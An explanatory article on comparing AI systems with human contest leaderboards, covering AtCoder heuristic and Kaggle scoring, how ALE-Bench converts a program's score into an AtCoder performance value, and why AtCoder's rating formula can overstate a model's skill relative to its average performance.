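# Ranking AI Systems Against Past Human Contest Leaderboards

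## How optimization and data-science contests rank people

Optimization and data-science contests are open competitions in which people write a program or build a predictive model, and the organizer ranks them by a numerical score. They differ from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where every problem has an intended solution and the judge marks a submission right or wrong. Here a formula, called the objective function, gives each valid entry a score, which entrants try to improve throughout the contest. Usually nobody knows the best possible score. A score of 1.8 million means little without other people's scores on the same problem, which is why these contests publish leaderboards. The people or teams on a leaderboard make up its field. Researchers also use leaderboards to compare AI systems with people, by scoring a system's entry with the contest's own formula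 and reporting where it ranks in the field.

### Scoring by an objective function

One example is a delivery problem from AtCoder Heuristic Contest 006 (AHC006), which AtCoder (2021), a Japanese company that runs programming contests, opened on 14 November 2021 and closed 240 minutes later. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) reprint the full statement in *ALE-Bench*, a benchmark built from AtCoder's past problems. A courier starts from an office in the middle of a square map whose coordinates run from 0 to 800. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The courier must choose exactly 50 orders, visit each order's restaurant before its destination, and finish back at the office. He can carry any number of meals at once. Travel time between two points is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance.

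If T is the total travel time, the score for one map is

score = 10⁸ / (1000 + T), rounded to a whole number.

Shortening a route from 5,000 to 4,500 raises its score from 16,667 points to 18,182, a gain of 1,515. Shortening one from 10,000 to 9,500 saves the same distance but gains only 433 points. The formula also favors uneven results. Routes of 4,000 and 6,000 on two maps earn more together than two routes of 5,000, so the leaderboard does not simply order people by average route length.

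Contestants submitted a program that finds a route. AtCoder ran each program on 100 maps, allowed it two seconds per map and added up the scores. A failure on any map reduced the whole submission's score to zero, and ties went to the earlier submission. There are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to pick 50 orders out of 1,000, even ignoring the order of the stops. No program can try them all, so each has to search for a good route within the two seconds.

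In some other AtCoder contests, a contestant's score depends on the other entrants' results. For AHC017, the organizer divided the lowest result any participant achieved on a test case by the contestant's own result. For AHC025, each contestant's rank on each test case replaced the raw score. Under such rules, one additional entrant can change everyone's total.

### Two families of contest

AtCoder holds roughly 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year. A heuristic is a method that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. According to Imajuku and colleagues, each contest draws about 1,000 people and presents a new problem, for instance in routing, planning or puzzle-solving. People compete alone, for about four hours in short contests and one to two weeks in long ones.

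During the contest, AtCoder runs each submission on 50 to 300 hidden inputs and posts the score on a live leaderboard. Contestants may resubmit without penalty, but AtCoder's rules made them wait five minutes between submissions in AHC012, a short contest, and thirty minutes in AHC025, a long one. They also receive a tool that generates inputs, so they can test on their own computers as often as they like. In a short contest, the leaderboard at closing time is normally final. After a long one, AtCoder runs each contestant's last working submission on a larger set of new inputs, and those results decide the ranking.

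Kaggle is the main platform for data-science contests. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). A typical competition supplies training examples with answers, such as medical scans with their diagnoses, and test examples without answers. Entrants train a model on the first set and use it to predict the answers for the second. Kaggle then scores the predictions against the withheld answers, using a metric such as the average error.

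Kaggle used to receive most entries as files of predictions, but it now mostly runs entrants' code on hidden data. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counted 26 medal-eligible prediction-file competitions and no code competitions in 2016, compared with 3 and 24 in 2024.

The host of a competition sets the maximum team size, the number of submissions allowed each day and the number of entries a team may put forward for final judging. According to Google's guide for hosts (2024), competitions usually last a couple of months or more, up to a maximum of a year. Kaggle's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, for example, allowed teams of up to three people, five submissions a day and two entries for final judging. Two teams could merge only if their combined submissions did not exceed the number a single team could have made by then. People entered alone in 73% of the Kaggle participations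 that Yao examined.

Kaggle competitions have two leaderboards. The host splits the test data into a public part, which determines the ranking shown during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking (*How to Host a Data Competition*, 2019). The split guards against overfitting, in which a team tunes its model to peculiarities of the public data that don't hold elsewhere.

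The M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales, shows how much the public and private rankings can differ. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05 because sales had risen in June in earlier years. This improved their public scores, but sales in June 2016 didn't follow that pattern. Some teams from the public top 100 fell steeply, and others that hadn't adjusted their forecasts climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places. M5 was an extreme case. Across Kaggle's competitions, Bönisch and Losaria found an average gap between public and private scores of about 5–10% of the range of public scores. But where hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a gap of that size can move a team many places.

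### Rank, percentile, performance, rating and medal

An entry's rank is one more than the number of entries that did better. Computing it requires all the entries' scores and the contest's rule for ties.

A percentile expresses rank as a share of the field, so tenth place among 1,000 is the top 1%. Calculating it requires knowing the size of the field, and therefore deciding whom to count. Many authors count from the top, so a lower number is better, but Yao subtracts the percentile from one, so a higher number is better.

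AtCoder gives each contestant a score for each contest, called performance, which is usually between 0 and 3500. It calculates performance from the contestant's rank and the strength of the field, which it estimates from the opponents' earlier records, using a method similar to chess's Elo ratings. Tenth place among experts therefore earns a higher performance than tenth place among beginners.

A rating combines one person's performances over many contests into a single number. Calculating it requires that person's contest history and, because each performance depends on the other entrants, the strength of every field they competed in. AtCoder's formula gives the most weight to a contestant's best results. Under AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System*, in force since January 2025, performances also lose value with age, and short contests in 2025 carried half the weight of long ones. Ratings from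 before and after this change are not fully comparable.

Kaggle awards medals to teams that rank above a threshold, which depends on how many teams took part. In *MLE-bench*, which presents a benchmark that OpenAI built from 75 Kaggle competitions, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as making a given medal reflect a similar achievement whatever the size of the competition. The calculation uses only a team's rank and the number of teams, so it does not account for how skilled those teams are. Some competitions award no medals.

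Kaggle also keeps a points ranking, and its formula makes plain how little of the field such a number can contain. A finish at rank r, in a team of n people, among N teams, t days after the deadline, is worth

(100,000 / √n) × r^(−0.75) × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ N) × e^(−t/500).

Each member of a team of four gets half the points a solo entrant would get for the same rank. Tenth place earns about 18% of the points for first. Increasing the field from 100 teams to 10,000 raises the points by less than half. Points lose half their value in about 346 days. The formula doesn't account for opponents' strength.

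Percentiles are the easiest of these numbers to misread, because the same score can yield several different percentiles. Suppose 20 people register for a contest where higher scores are better, and 12 of them submit an entry that receives a score.

| Contestant | Score | Earlier contests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 14 |
| B | 950 | 9 |
| C | 910 | 22 |
| D | 880 | 2 |
| E | 860 | 11 |
| F | 820 | 0 |
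| G | 790 | 6 |
| H | 700 | 1 |
| I | 640 | 0 |
| J | 520 | 3 |
| K | 410 | 0 |
| L | 150 | 1 |

A new program that scores 870 could rank near the top fifth or below the middle, depending on which people are counted. Four people did better, which is 20% of the 20 registrants but 33% of the 12 who scored. If only regulars count, meaning people with at least five earlier contests, the field is A, B, C, E and G, and three of those five, or 60%, did better.

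Real leaderboards also require a choice about which entries to count. The list of AtCoder ratings that accompanies ALE-Bench covers 6,139 active users, but Imajuku and colleagues' distribution of human ratings includes only people who have entered at least five contests, because a rating from fewer can be far below a person's real skill. Kaggle hosts can add their own benchmark entries to the leaderboard, and Yao excludes these when counting teams.

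### Live and retrospective entries

A live entry competes while the contest is running, on a problem that is new to everyone and under the same time limit as the other entries. For a retrospective entry, someone produces a solution to the problem after the contest ends, scores it and looks up where that score would have fallen on the final leaderboard. People do this for practice, and AtCoder's page for AHC006 keeps virtual standings separate from the official ones.

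A contest's final leaderboard shows only what people achieved by the deadline. Imajuku and colleagues note that participants who keep improving their programs afterwards often surpass the contest's best score. A retrospective entry that ranks first has therefore beaten what the contestants achieved in four hours or two weeks, which may be well short of what they could do with more time.

The latecomer also has a disadvantage, because it cannot watch rivals' scores change. In a live AtCoder contest, a sudden jump in a rival's score can suggest that a better approach exists. ALE-Bench cannot reproduce this because AtCoder treats the minute-by-minute scores as confidential.

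### Conditions that have to match

A placement means the same thing for a new entrant as for a person on the leaderboard only if both worked under comparable conditions. Seven conditions matter most.

- Time, which includes hours of work as well as the length of the contest. A Kaggle competition that stays open for three months does not represent three months of labor. Chan and colleagues judged that in 22 of their 75 competitions an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, apart from the time a computer needs to train the models.

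- Computing power, both for developing an entry and for running it. AtCoder runs everybody's program under the same limits, but contestants develop on whatever machine they own. Kaggle lends its users a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and many of them use their own hardware as well.

- Team size. A solo contestant on AtCoder and a Kaggle team of three each occupy one line of a leaderboard.

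- Information available to the entrant. AtCoder forbids contestants to publish solutions before the end, whereas Google advises Kaggle hosts to encourage discussion and shared code from early on. Once a contest is over, far more becomes public. Bönisch and Losaria collected 4,419 write-ups in which Kaggle teams, mostly high-placed ones, explained their solutions.

- Feedback during the contest. A five-minute wait allows about 48 scored submissions in four hours, and a thirty-minute wait about 400 in 200 hours. Five entries a day for 60 days make 300. It also matters which data produce the feedback, since a Kaggle team that could see its private score after every attempt could tune its model to the final test.

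- Test data. Scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same hidden cases, or from new ones that are equally hard. Kaggle hosts often keep the test answers secret even after the competition, so a latecomer may have to be scored on a substitute.

- Composition of the field. AtCoder invites beginners as well as experts, and the tools that contestants may use change over time. Under AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), contestants in short contests may in principle no longer use generative AI from 29 August 2026, apart from a few exceptions such as approved code completion. Until then AtCoder had broadly allowed it, though not for automated trial and error. Tenth place in a short contest of early 2026 and tenth place in one that autumn are thus results against people with different tools.

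## ALE-Bench: from a program's score to an AtCoder performance value

ALE-Bench lets an AI system make a retrospective entry in a finished AtCoder heuristic contest. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, built it with AtCoder in 2025. The AI system reads the contest problem and submits a program, and ALE-Bench's software works out where that program would have ranked among the original contestants. The software then converts the rank into a performance, AtCoder's value for a result in a single contest.

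### What the benchmark contains

By 1 May 2025, AtCoder had held 49 rated heuristic contests. Imajuku and colleagues took 40 problems from them, all written by AtCoder itself. Twenty-three come from short contests, lasting 3.5 to 6 hours, and 17 from long ones, lasting 199 to 367 hours. Forty problems is small for a benchmark, but Imajuku and colleagues argue that each one involves hours of trial and error, so lucky and unlucky steps tend to cancel out. That reduces the luck within a problem, but an AI system's average still depends on which kinds of problem AtCoder happened to set.

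Each problem comes with its statement, a scorer, visualizers and a leaderboard. The scorer computes an entry's score on each test case. A visualizer draws what a program did on a given input, such as the map and the route for the courier problem of AHC006. Contestants normally cannot read the scorer's source code, but they do receive a visualizer that contains much of the same code, so Imajuku and colleagues think publishing the scorer gives AI systems little advantage.

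The visualizer also generates new inputs from a random seed. The same tools generated all the benchmark's test cases, so an AI system can practice on the kind of input used to rank it.

ALE-Bench also has a lite set of 10 problems, five short and five long. One of the paper's authors, who helps run AtCoder's heuristic contests, chose them for variety and relatively high difficulty.

### A session, step by step

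A session is one attempt by one AI system at one problem. In the sample code on Imajuku and colleagues' conference poster, a session takes three lines of Python, one each to start the session, request a program from the AI system, and submit the program.

1. The timer starts. It runs in real time and stops at the length of the original contest, which is 4 hours for AHC006 and 343 hours for AHC008. The system may finish early.

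2. The system reads the problem. Besides the statement, it learns the time and memory limits, whether a high or a low score is better, and whether the program must exchange messages with the judge while it runs.

3. The system writes a program and tests it. The software compiles the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of AtCoder's judging environment, on 50 fixed public cases. It returns the score on each case, the program's output, its running time and memory use, and any error messages. The system can repeat this as often as time allows, on the public cases or on inputs it has generated itself. It can also look at the visualizer's pictures, although most of the paper's own experiments used only text.

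4. The system submits one program. The software runs it on the private cases, which in the full version are the same ones that decided the original contest. It then reports the detailed results, the rank and the performance, and the session is over.

In short contests such as AHC006, people's best score on the live leaderboard was also their final score, so someone who submitted 20 slightly different programs had 20 tries at the final cases. An AI system in ALE-Bench gets only one try and must choose its program using local tests. This puts the AI system at a disadvantage, though probably a small one, because it can generate as many practice inputs as it has time to run. The rules are more similar in long contests, where people's final ranking also depends on a single submission.

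### From score to rank: an invented contest

A small invented contest shows how the conversion works. It uses AHC006's formula, in which a route of length T earns 10⁸ / (1000 + T) points, but has only two maps and five human contestants. Each contestant has an internal rating, which is AtCoder's estimate of their strength before the contest.

| Place | Total score (invented) | Internal rating (invented) | Performance |
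|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,900 | 2000 | 2505 |
| 2 | 36,400 | 2400 | 2013 |
| 3 | 35,100 | 1200 | 1600 |
| 4 | 33,000 | 1600 | 1187 |
| 5 | 29,500 | 800 | 695 |

An AI system submits a program that finds routes of length 4,000 and 5,250. The routes earn 20,000 and 16,000 points, for a total of 36,000. Two people in the original contest scored higher, so the program's equivalent rank is third. Third place in that contest corresponded to a performance value of 1600, and ALE-Bench gives the AI system the same value.

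A performance reflects how many people the program beat, not by how much. The program scored 400 points less than second place and 900 more than the person in third, yet it receives the same performance as that person. Another 401 points, about 1% more, would have raised its performance to 2013. In a real field of 1,000, the difference in performance between neighboring ranks is usually much smaller.

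### The performance equation

The performances in the table's last column come from AtCoder's Elo-type equation. Imajuku and colleagues cite AtCoder's document *AtCoder Rating System ver. 1.00* for the method. Acgo, a Chinese programming-contest site that modeled its own ratings on that document, prints the equation in this form:

Σ 1 / (1 + 6^((X − Aᵢ)/400)) = r − 0.5

Here r is the contestant's rank. Tied contestants each get the average of the places they occupy, so four contestants tied for third through sixth place all have rank 4.5.

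Aᵢ is the internal rating of contestant i. It is a weighted average of that person's earlier performances, in which each contest counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. A result from seven contests before the latest therefore has about half the latest result's weight.

X is the unknown performance. Each fraction in the sum estimates the chance that contestant i finishes ahead of someone of strength X. If the two are equally strong, the chance is one half. If contestant i is 400 points stronger, it is 6/7, or about 86%, and at 800 points it is 36/37, or about 97%. The chess formula has a 10 where AtCoder's has a 6, so a 400-point lead in chess means a 91% chance.

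Adding up these chances for the whole field gives the number of people expected to finish ahead of a contestant of strength X, except that the sum also includes the contestant's own entry. A contestant who performs exactly at their usual level adds 0.5 to their own sum. Their expected rank is one more than the expected number of other people ahead of them, so it equals the full sum plus 0.5. This is why 0.5 appears on the right side of the equation.

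For third place in the invented contest, the right-hand side is 2.5. Trying X = 1600 gives

0.973 + 0.857 + 0.500 + 0.143 + 0.027 = 2.500

for the people rated 2400, 2000, 1600, 1200 and 800, so 1600 is the answer. The person who came third had an internal rating of only 1200, but the result would have been the same for any of the five, because the sum always covers the whole field.

No simple formula gives X, so a computer finds it by trial. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a paper on biases in ratings of language models, explains the procedure for Codeforces, another programming-contest site. If a first guess of 1,500 implies 500th place and the model actually finished higher, the next guess must be above 1,500. Because the sum always falls as X rises, the computer can keep halving the range of possible values until X is as precise as needed.

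A newcomer has no earlier performances to average, so AtCoder has to assume a strength. In *Updating the Internal Rating for First-Time Participants*, AtCoder announced that it was raising the assumed value from 800 to 1200. It had used the old value for six years and believed newcomers had become stronger in that time. The assumption affects every participant's result. If the weakest person in the invented contest had a rating of 1200 instead of 800, the performance value for third place would be 1641 instead of 1600.

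AtCoder's examples in that notice come from its contests with exact answers, which it rates separately from heuristic contests. If newcomers to heuristic contests improved in the same way, a performance of 1600 took somewhat more skill in 2025 than in 2021, but ALE-Bench counts the two as equal in its average.

### What ALE-Bench simplifies

ALE-Bench looks up an AI system's rank in a table of the ranks and performances from the original contest, instead of solving this equation. AtCoder's change to its heuristic ratings in January 2025 did not affect these tables, because AtCoder recalculated people's ratings but did not change past contest results.

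*CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that places language models in Codeforces contests, uses the more laborious method. For each contest, it takes the ratings of all the human participants and solves an equation of the same type, with 10 in place of 6, to find the rating that corresponds to the model's rank.

The two methods can disagree because AtCoder's calculation includes every entrant's rating. If the AI system had taken part in the invented contest as a sixth contestant, AtCoder's sum would have included a sixth term for the system's own internal rating. Third place would then have given a performance value of about 1803 if that rating was 1800, or about 1648 if the system was a newcomer with an assumed strength of 1200, whereas the lookup gives 1600 in both cases.

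With 1,000 contestants the discrepancy is tiny, because one extra term changes the sum by less than one place. It matters most at the top of the ranking, where moving up one place can add more than a hundred points.

Ties leave gaps in the lookup table, which ALE-Bench fills by linear interpolation between neighboring values. Suppose three people tied for 11th to 13th place, 10th place had a performance of 2400, and 14th place had 2320 (again, invented numbers). A program that beats all three but loses to the person in 10th place has rank 11. This is a quarter of the way from 10 to 14, so its performance is 2380.

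ALE-Bench also leaves out a correction for very low values. The equation can yield negative numbers for people near the bottom of a weak field, and AtCoder adjusts anything below 400 so that it stays positive. The formula that Acgo prints for ratings, and that siman-man (2023), in *AHC rating calculation*, uses in a short program for heuristic ratings, replaces a value v below 400 with

400 / e^((400 − v)/400).

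The correction changes 0 to 147 and −400 to 54. ALE-Bench applies it when computing an overall rating but not to single performances, so a very low result lowers an average of performances more than it would if corrected. A system with results of 1200 and −400 averages 400, but would average 627 with the correction. This affects weak systems most. When Imajuku and colleagues had models answer without refinement, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell below 400 on a quarter of the problems, compared with about 4% of results for people.

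### When a score depends on the other entrants

In the courier problem, a program's total does not depend on who else takes part, so ALE-Bench only has to find where that total falls on the old leaderboard. In contests with relative scores, such as AHC016, AHC017 and AHC025, the old totals are no longer valid once a new entrant joins. In AHC016, for example, an entrant's score on a case is their raw result divided by the highest raw result anyone achieved.

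For these problems, ALE-Bench stores every contestant's raw result on every case. When an AI system submits, the software adds the system's results to the stored ones, rescores every entrant on each case, and sorts the entrants by their new totals.

Another invented contest shows why this is necessary. Three people, P, Q and R, compete on two cases under AHC017's rule. An entrant's score on each case is the lowest cost anyone achieved divided by the entrant's own cost, and the highest total wins.

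| Entrant | Cost, case 1 | Cost, case 2 | Total without the AI | Total with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 200 | 1.00 + 0.55 = 1.55 | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 |
| Q | 200 | 110 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 |
| R | 125 | 220 | 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 |
| AI | 50 | 300 | – | 1.00 + 0.37 = 1.37 |

On the first case, the AI's program achieves half the previous best cost, which halves everyone else's score there. On the second case, it does worse than all three people, so their scores don't change. P, whose score depended on the first case, loses the most and falls from first to second among the people, behind Q.

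The AI's 1.37 ranks first against the recalculated totals, but it would rank third against the old ones, behind P's 1.55 and Q's 1.50.

The same costs give a different result under AHC025's rule, which counts only ranks. The AI is first on one case and last on the other, so its ranks add up to 5. P is second on both cases and wins with 4, while Q ties with the AI on 5. A very good result can make up for a poor one under AHC017's rule, but it counts no more than a narrow win under AHC025's. An AI system whose programs do very well on some inputs and badly on others will therefore place higher in some contests than in others, even with the same pattern of raw results.

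ALE-Bench uses the recalculation only to determine the AI's rank. It still looks up the performance for that rank in the original table, where P finished ahead of Q.

### Which conditions match the original contest

Imajuku and colleagues designed ALE-Bench so that people and AI systems would compete on equal terms. It runs finished programs under conditions close to AtCoder's, but the conditions for writing them differ more.

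| Condition | People in the original contest | AI system in ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Contest length | 3.5 to 367 hours | Same maximum |
| Time limit for the program | Usually 2 to 10 seconds per case | Same |
| Judging processor | AtCoder's, slightly slower before summer 2023 | The newer type for all problems |
| Compilers and libraries | Those of the time | AtCoder's 2023 versions for all problems |
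| Final test cases | AtCoder's hidden cases | Same cases in the full version |
| Submissions to hidden cases | Many | One |
| Live leaderboard | Yes | No |
| Computing power for development | The contestant's own | Unlimited |

The processor matters because heuristic programs usually search until their time runs out. On a faster machine, the same program tries more solutions in two seconds and often finds a better one. ALE-Bench therefore specifies AtCoder's current judging processor, an Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C running at 2.90 GHz, which anyone can rent from Amazon. Researchers may report results from other hardware if they describe it. A program cannot gain time by splitting its work among several processor cores, because the software records the longer of elapsed time and total processor time. AtCoder does not publish every detail of how it measures time and memory, so the sandbox matches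 its judging system closely but not exactly.

Roughly half of the 40 contests took place before AtCoder moved to this processor and to newer versions of its programming languages, so for those contests an AI system's program runs on a slightly better machine than the human programs did. Imajuku and colleagues reran some of the old solutions in the new environment and judged the effect minor, since scores and ranks changed little. This is good evidence about the machine, because the programs were the same in both runs, but it doesn't address what a contestant in 2021 might have written with the libraries and methods available in 2025.

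The largest difference is in computing power during development, which the rules don't limit. Imajuku and colleagues rented machines with 64 physical cores, and each machine worked on up to four problems at once. They ran up to 13 test cases at the same time, so testing a program on 50 cases took about ten seconds. If each case takes two seconds, a person who runs them one after another waits 100 seconds. Sakana AI estimates in its announcement, *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, that a person revises their code at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while an AI model can make about 100 revisions.

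Human contestants can have a time advantage over the AI systems. ALE-Bench allows an AI system as much time as the contestants had, but Imajuku and colleagues stopped even their longest runs after four hours. On problems from long contests, their AI systems used about 2% or less of the time available to contestants, although few contestants can have worked around the clock for a week or two.

Other rules limit outside help. Nobody may assist the AI system after it has received the problem, except to restart it after a technical failure such as a network outage. The system may search the web for programming concepts and use public libraries, but it may not open pages that mention AtCoder, AHC or the name of the problem, or reuse code that is recognizably another contestant's complete submission. It also may not see the private cases or individual contestants' raw scores. These rules restrict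 what a system looks up during a session, but they cannot remove what a model learned in training.

### The lite set and the public leaderboard

Testing on the lite set takes less computation, but the comparison with people is somewhat weaker. The lite set has 5 public cases per problem instead of the full version's 50. It keeps all the private cases for short contests, but only the first 10% for long contests, which typically have thousands.

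The lite set has only a tenth of the cases, so the original ranking doesn't apply to it. ALE-Bench therefore includes a leaderboard rebuilt from the human contestants' results on those cases alone. This compares people and AI systems on the same cases, but the ranking is less certain. If results vary independently from case to case, the random error in the average is about three times as large as on the full set. A rank on the lite set also doesn't correspond exactly to a place in the real contest.

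The choice of problems also affects results. Imajuku and colleagues converted their runs on the full set to the lite set. The average performance of o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 1520 to 1411, and its position relative to people dropped from the top 22.3% to the top 31.2%. The averages of the other two converted models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 201 and 154 points. The models had not changed, so results on the two sets are not interchangeable. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the full set for comparing AI systems with people and intend the lite set for comparing AI systems with one another.

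Published results can also differ in how researchers chose the program to submit. In a normal session, the AI system submits the program it considers its best. For the basic entries on Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), as updated in March 2026, the company instead samples 15 responses from a model, runs them on 50 local cases and submits the one with the median score. This measures a typical first attempt, so the performance is likely to be lower than if the company submitted the best of the 15.

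## ALE-Bench: why a contest rating can overstate an AI system's skill

In 2025, Imajuku and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high on ALE-Bench, having it refine its programs for four hours on each of the 40 problems. Its AtCoder rating was 2104, in the top 11.8% of rated people, but its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%. Both numbers are calculated from the same 40 performance values, each looked up from the program's rank in the original contest. The rating is higher because AtCoder's formula gives most of the weight to a contestant's best results.

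After each program, the model received that program's scores on the 50 public cases. Because the full conversation would soon have become too long for the model to process, each new request contained only the problem, the model's summary of its attempts, its best program and its latest one. The program with the highest public score became the final entry. Imajuku and colleagues ran the model only once on each problem, so luck may have affected some of the 40 results.

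### AtCoder's rating formula

When the heuristic contests began in 2021, AtCoder announced a rating that would not fall after a poor contest. The company later explained through its account on the programming site Codeforces (atcoder_official) that the rating emphasizes a contestant's best performance rather than the average. According to Imajuku and colleagues, the design is meant to remove the incentive to submit only when a high rank looks likely, and to encourage people to try risky strategies that might succeed.

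The formula has two steps, which siman-man wrote out as code in 2023.

1. Turn each performance P into 100 values, P − 724.5 × ln j, for j = 1, 2, …, 100. The first value is P itself, the second is 502 points lower and the third is 796 points lower.

2. Put the values from all contests into one list, sort it from highest to lowest, and take a weighted average of the top 100, called Q₁ to Q₁₀₀:

Rating = (R × Q₁ + R² × Q₂ + … + R¹⁰⁰ × Q₁₀₀) / (R + R² + … + R¹⁰⁰), where R is about 0.827.

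The highest value carries 17% of the weight, the top five carry 61% and the top ten 85%. A bad result can't lower the rating, because adding values to a list sorted from highest to lowest never reduces the value at any position.

The reduced copies in step 1 lower the ratings of people with few results. Someone who performs at exactly 1500 in every contest has a rating of 500 after one, 1244 after five, 1417 after ten and 1500 after forty.

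Version 2 of the formula, from January 2025, adds the discount for age, so a rating can now decline as results get older. It also adds the contest weights. AtCoder explains that one result in a contest of weight 1 counts as much as the same result achieved twice in contests of weight 0.5. The worked examples below use the 2023 version, which has neither adjustment.

### The same average, different ratings

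Suppose one contestant always performs at 1500, and another performs at 2100 in half the contests and at 900 in the rest.

| Results (invented) | Average performance | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1500 | 1500 | 1417 |
| Five of 2100, five of 900 | 1500 | 1845 |
| Five of 2100, five of 0 | 1050 | 1844 |
| Forty of 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| Twenty of 2100, twenty of 900 | 1500 | 2089 |

After ten contests, the erratic contestant's rating is 428 points higher than the steady one's. Replacing the erratic contestant's five 900s with zeros lowers their average performance by 450 points and their rating by one point. After forty contests, their rating is almost as high as their good results.

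Two models in Imajuku and colleagues' experiment resembled this invented pair. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini had average performances of 1220 and 1217, but their ratings were 1891 and 1636. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how little a failure lowers a rating. Some of its programs ran so close to the time limit that they overran on a few hidden cases and scored zero. Its performance on its two worst problems was 123 and −70. Without those two problems, its average would have been 1422 instead of 1352, but its rating under the 2023 formula would have been the same.

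For o4-mini-high, the 2023 formula gives a rating of about 2190. The official rating of 2104 is probably lower because of the discounts in version 2. The model performed above 2000 on six problems, and those results carry 68% of the weight. If it had skipped the other 34 problems, its rating would still have been about 2160.

A rating can also understate an AI system's skill when it is based on few results. On the 10 problems of the lite set, o4-mini-high's rating was 1386, in the top 48.2%, while its average performance of 1411 was in the top 31.2%. It had no result above 2000 on these problems, and the formula lowers the rating of anyone with only ten results.

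### Comparison with people at the same rating

If a rating of 2104 meant the same for the model as for a person, the model's results should resemble those of people with similar ratings. Imajuku and colleagues compared the model's results with AtCoder's records of 56 people rated between 2050 and 2150, who had entered 27 contests on average.

| | o4-mini-high | People rated 2050–2150 | People rated 1600–1700 |
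|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1520 | 1653 | 1408 |
| Results of 1600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% | 33.9% |
| Results of 2000 or more | 15.0% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| Results of 2400 or more | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

The model reached 2400 slightly more often than its human peers, but it reached 1600 only about as often as people rated 1600–1700. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that the gap between its strengths and weaknesses was much wider than a person's, and that the rating overstated its skill.

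The evidence is much stronger for the 1600 level than for the 2400 level. At the 2400 level, the model's 5.0% is two problems out of 40, and one fewer would have put it below the human figure. At the 1600 level, the model succeeded on 13 problems, whereas a person with a 56.2% success rate would succeed on 22 or 23 on average. If the problems are independent, such a person would do as badly as the model well under 1% of the time.

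Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend evaluating AI systems by average performance, because a single very high result can inflate a rating, and because an AI system attempts every problem in a fixed set and so doesn't need to be rewarded for taking part. They also recommend looking at the distribution of results, since a system that excels at a few kinds of problem can have the same average as one that does fairly well on all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts ALE-Bench results by average performance by default.

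Average performance is also an imperfect way to compare a model with people, because a person's average covers only the contests they chose to enter and includes results from when they were still learning. It may therefore understate how well an experienced contestant performs now. Judging by the human averages, an average of 1520 corresponds to a rating between 1800 and 1950, lower than 2104 but higher than the 1600–1700 suggested by the model's success rate at the 1600 level.

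### Which people the percentile counts

The percentiles count only people who have entered at least five contests. Judging by the published tables, that is about 2,200 of AtCoder's 6,139 active users, since 566 people in this group had ratings between 800 and 1200, a range that covers about a quarter of the percentile scale.

The model's rating of 2104 puts it in the top 11.8% of the 2,200 people with at least five contests, or about 260 people. Few people with fewer contests could reach that rating, because someone with four would need a performance of about 2440 in every one. The same rating therefore puts the model in the top 4% of all 6,139 active users.

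The narrower group gives the fairer comparison, because the model's rating rests on 40 results and isn't held down as a newcomer's is.

### Fewer hours, more attempts

The model had about as much time as people did in short contests, but only four hours for problems that people had one to two weeks to work on.

However, it made far more attempts than a person would. Imajuku and colleagues put the number at more than 100 programs, while Sakana AI estimates that a person makes at most a dozen revisions. The costs Imajuku and colleagues report, $7.17 per problem and 4.7 cents per response, work out to about 150 responses per problem, or one every 95 seconds.

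In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of quality. If one side makes 150 attempts and the other makes 12, each of the 162 is equally likely to be the best, so the first side has a 150/162, or 93%, chance of winning. Every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 Elo points. This shows that a large number of attempts can produce a high rank without any single attempt being especially good. It isn't an estimate of o4-mini-high's advantage, because revisions of one program aren't independent draws and a person's revision may contain much more thought than a model's.

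The advantage was much larger in short contests. Without refinement, o4-mini-high's average performance was 866 on short problems and 808 on long ones. Four hours of refinement raised these averages to 1677 and 1307, widening the gap from 58 points to 370. The other models that refined their programs also did better on short problems, by 88 to 179 points. People's averages were almost identical, at 1252 and 1257.

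Most of the model's shortfall against people with similar ratings also came from long contests. It reached a performance of 1600 on 12 of the 23 short problems (52%), close to the 56.2% those people achieved across both formats. It reached 1600 on one of the 17 long problems, with a performance of 1602. All six of its results above 2000 came from short contests that suit simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

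These results don't show whether the model lacked time or ability in the long contests. Its public score on AHC045, a 240-hour contest, barely improved during the four hours, which suggests that more time alone would not have helped much on that problem.

Liu and colleagues gave two newer agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, far more time on AHC014, a contest in which people had 340 hours. They compared the best program that each agent and each group of people had produced by successive points in time. In runs rated for up to 72 hours, the agents leveled off within a day, while the people kept improving for days. The contest's top ten eventually overtook both agents. This is strong evidence that extra time helped the best people more than it helped these agents, but it comes from one contest and doesn't show how the agents compared with ordinary contestants.

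### Scores in late 2026

AI systems have improved on ALE-Bench since 2025. Most results for complete agents use the lite set, on which Sakana AI's ALE-Agent averaged 1879.

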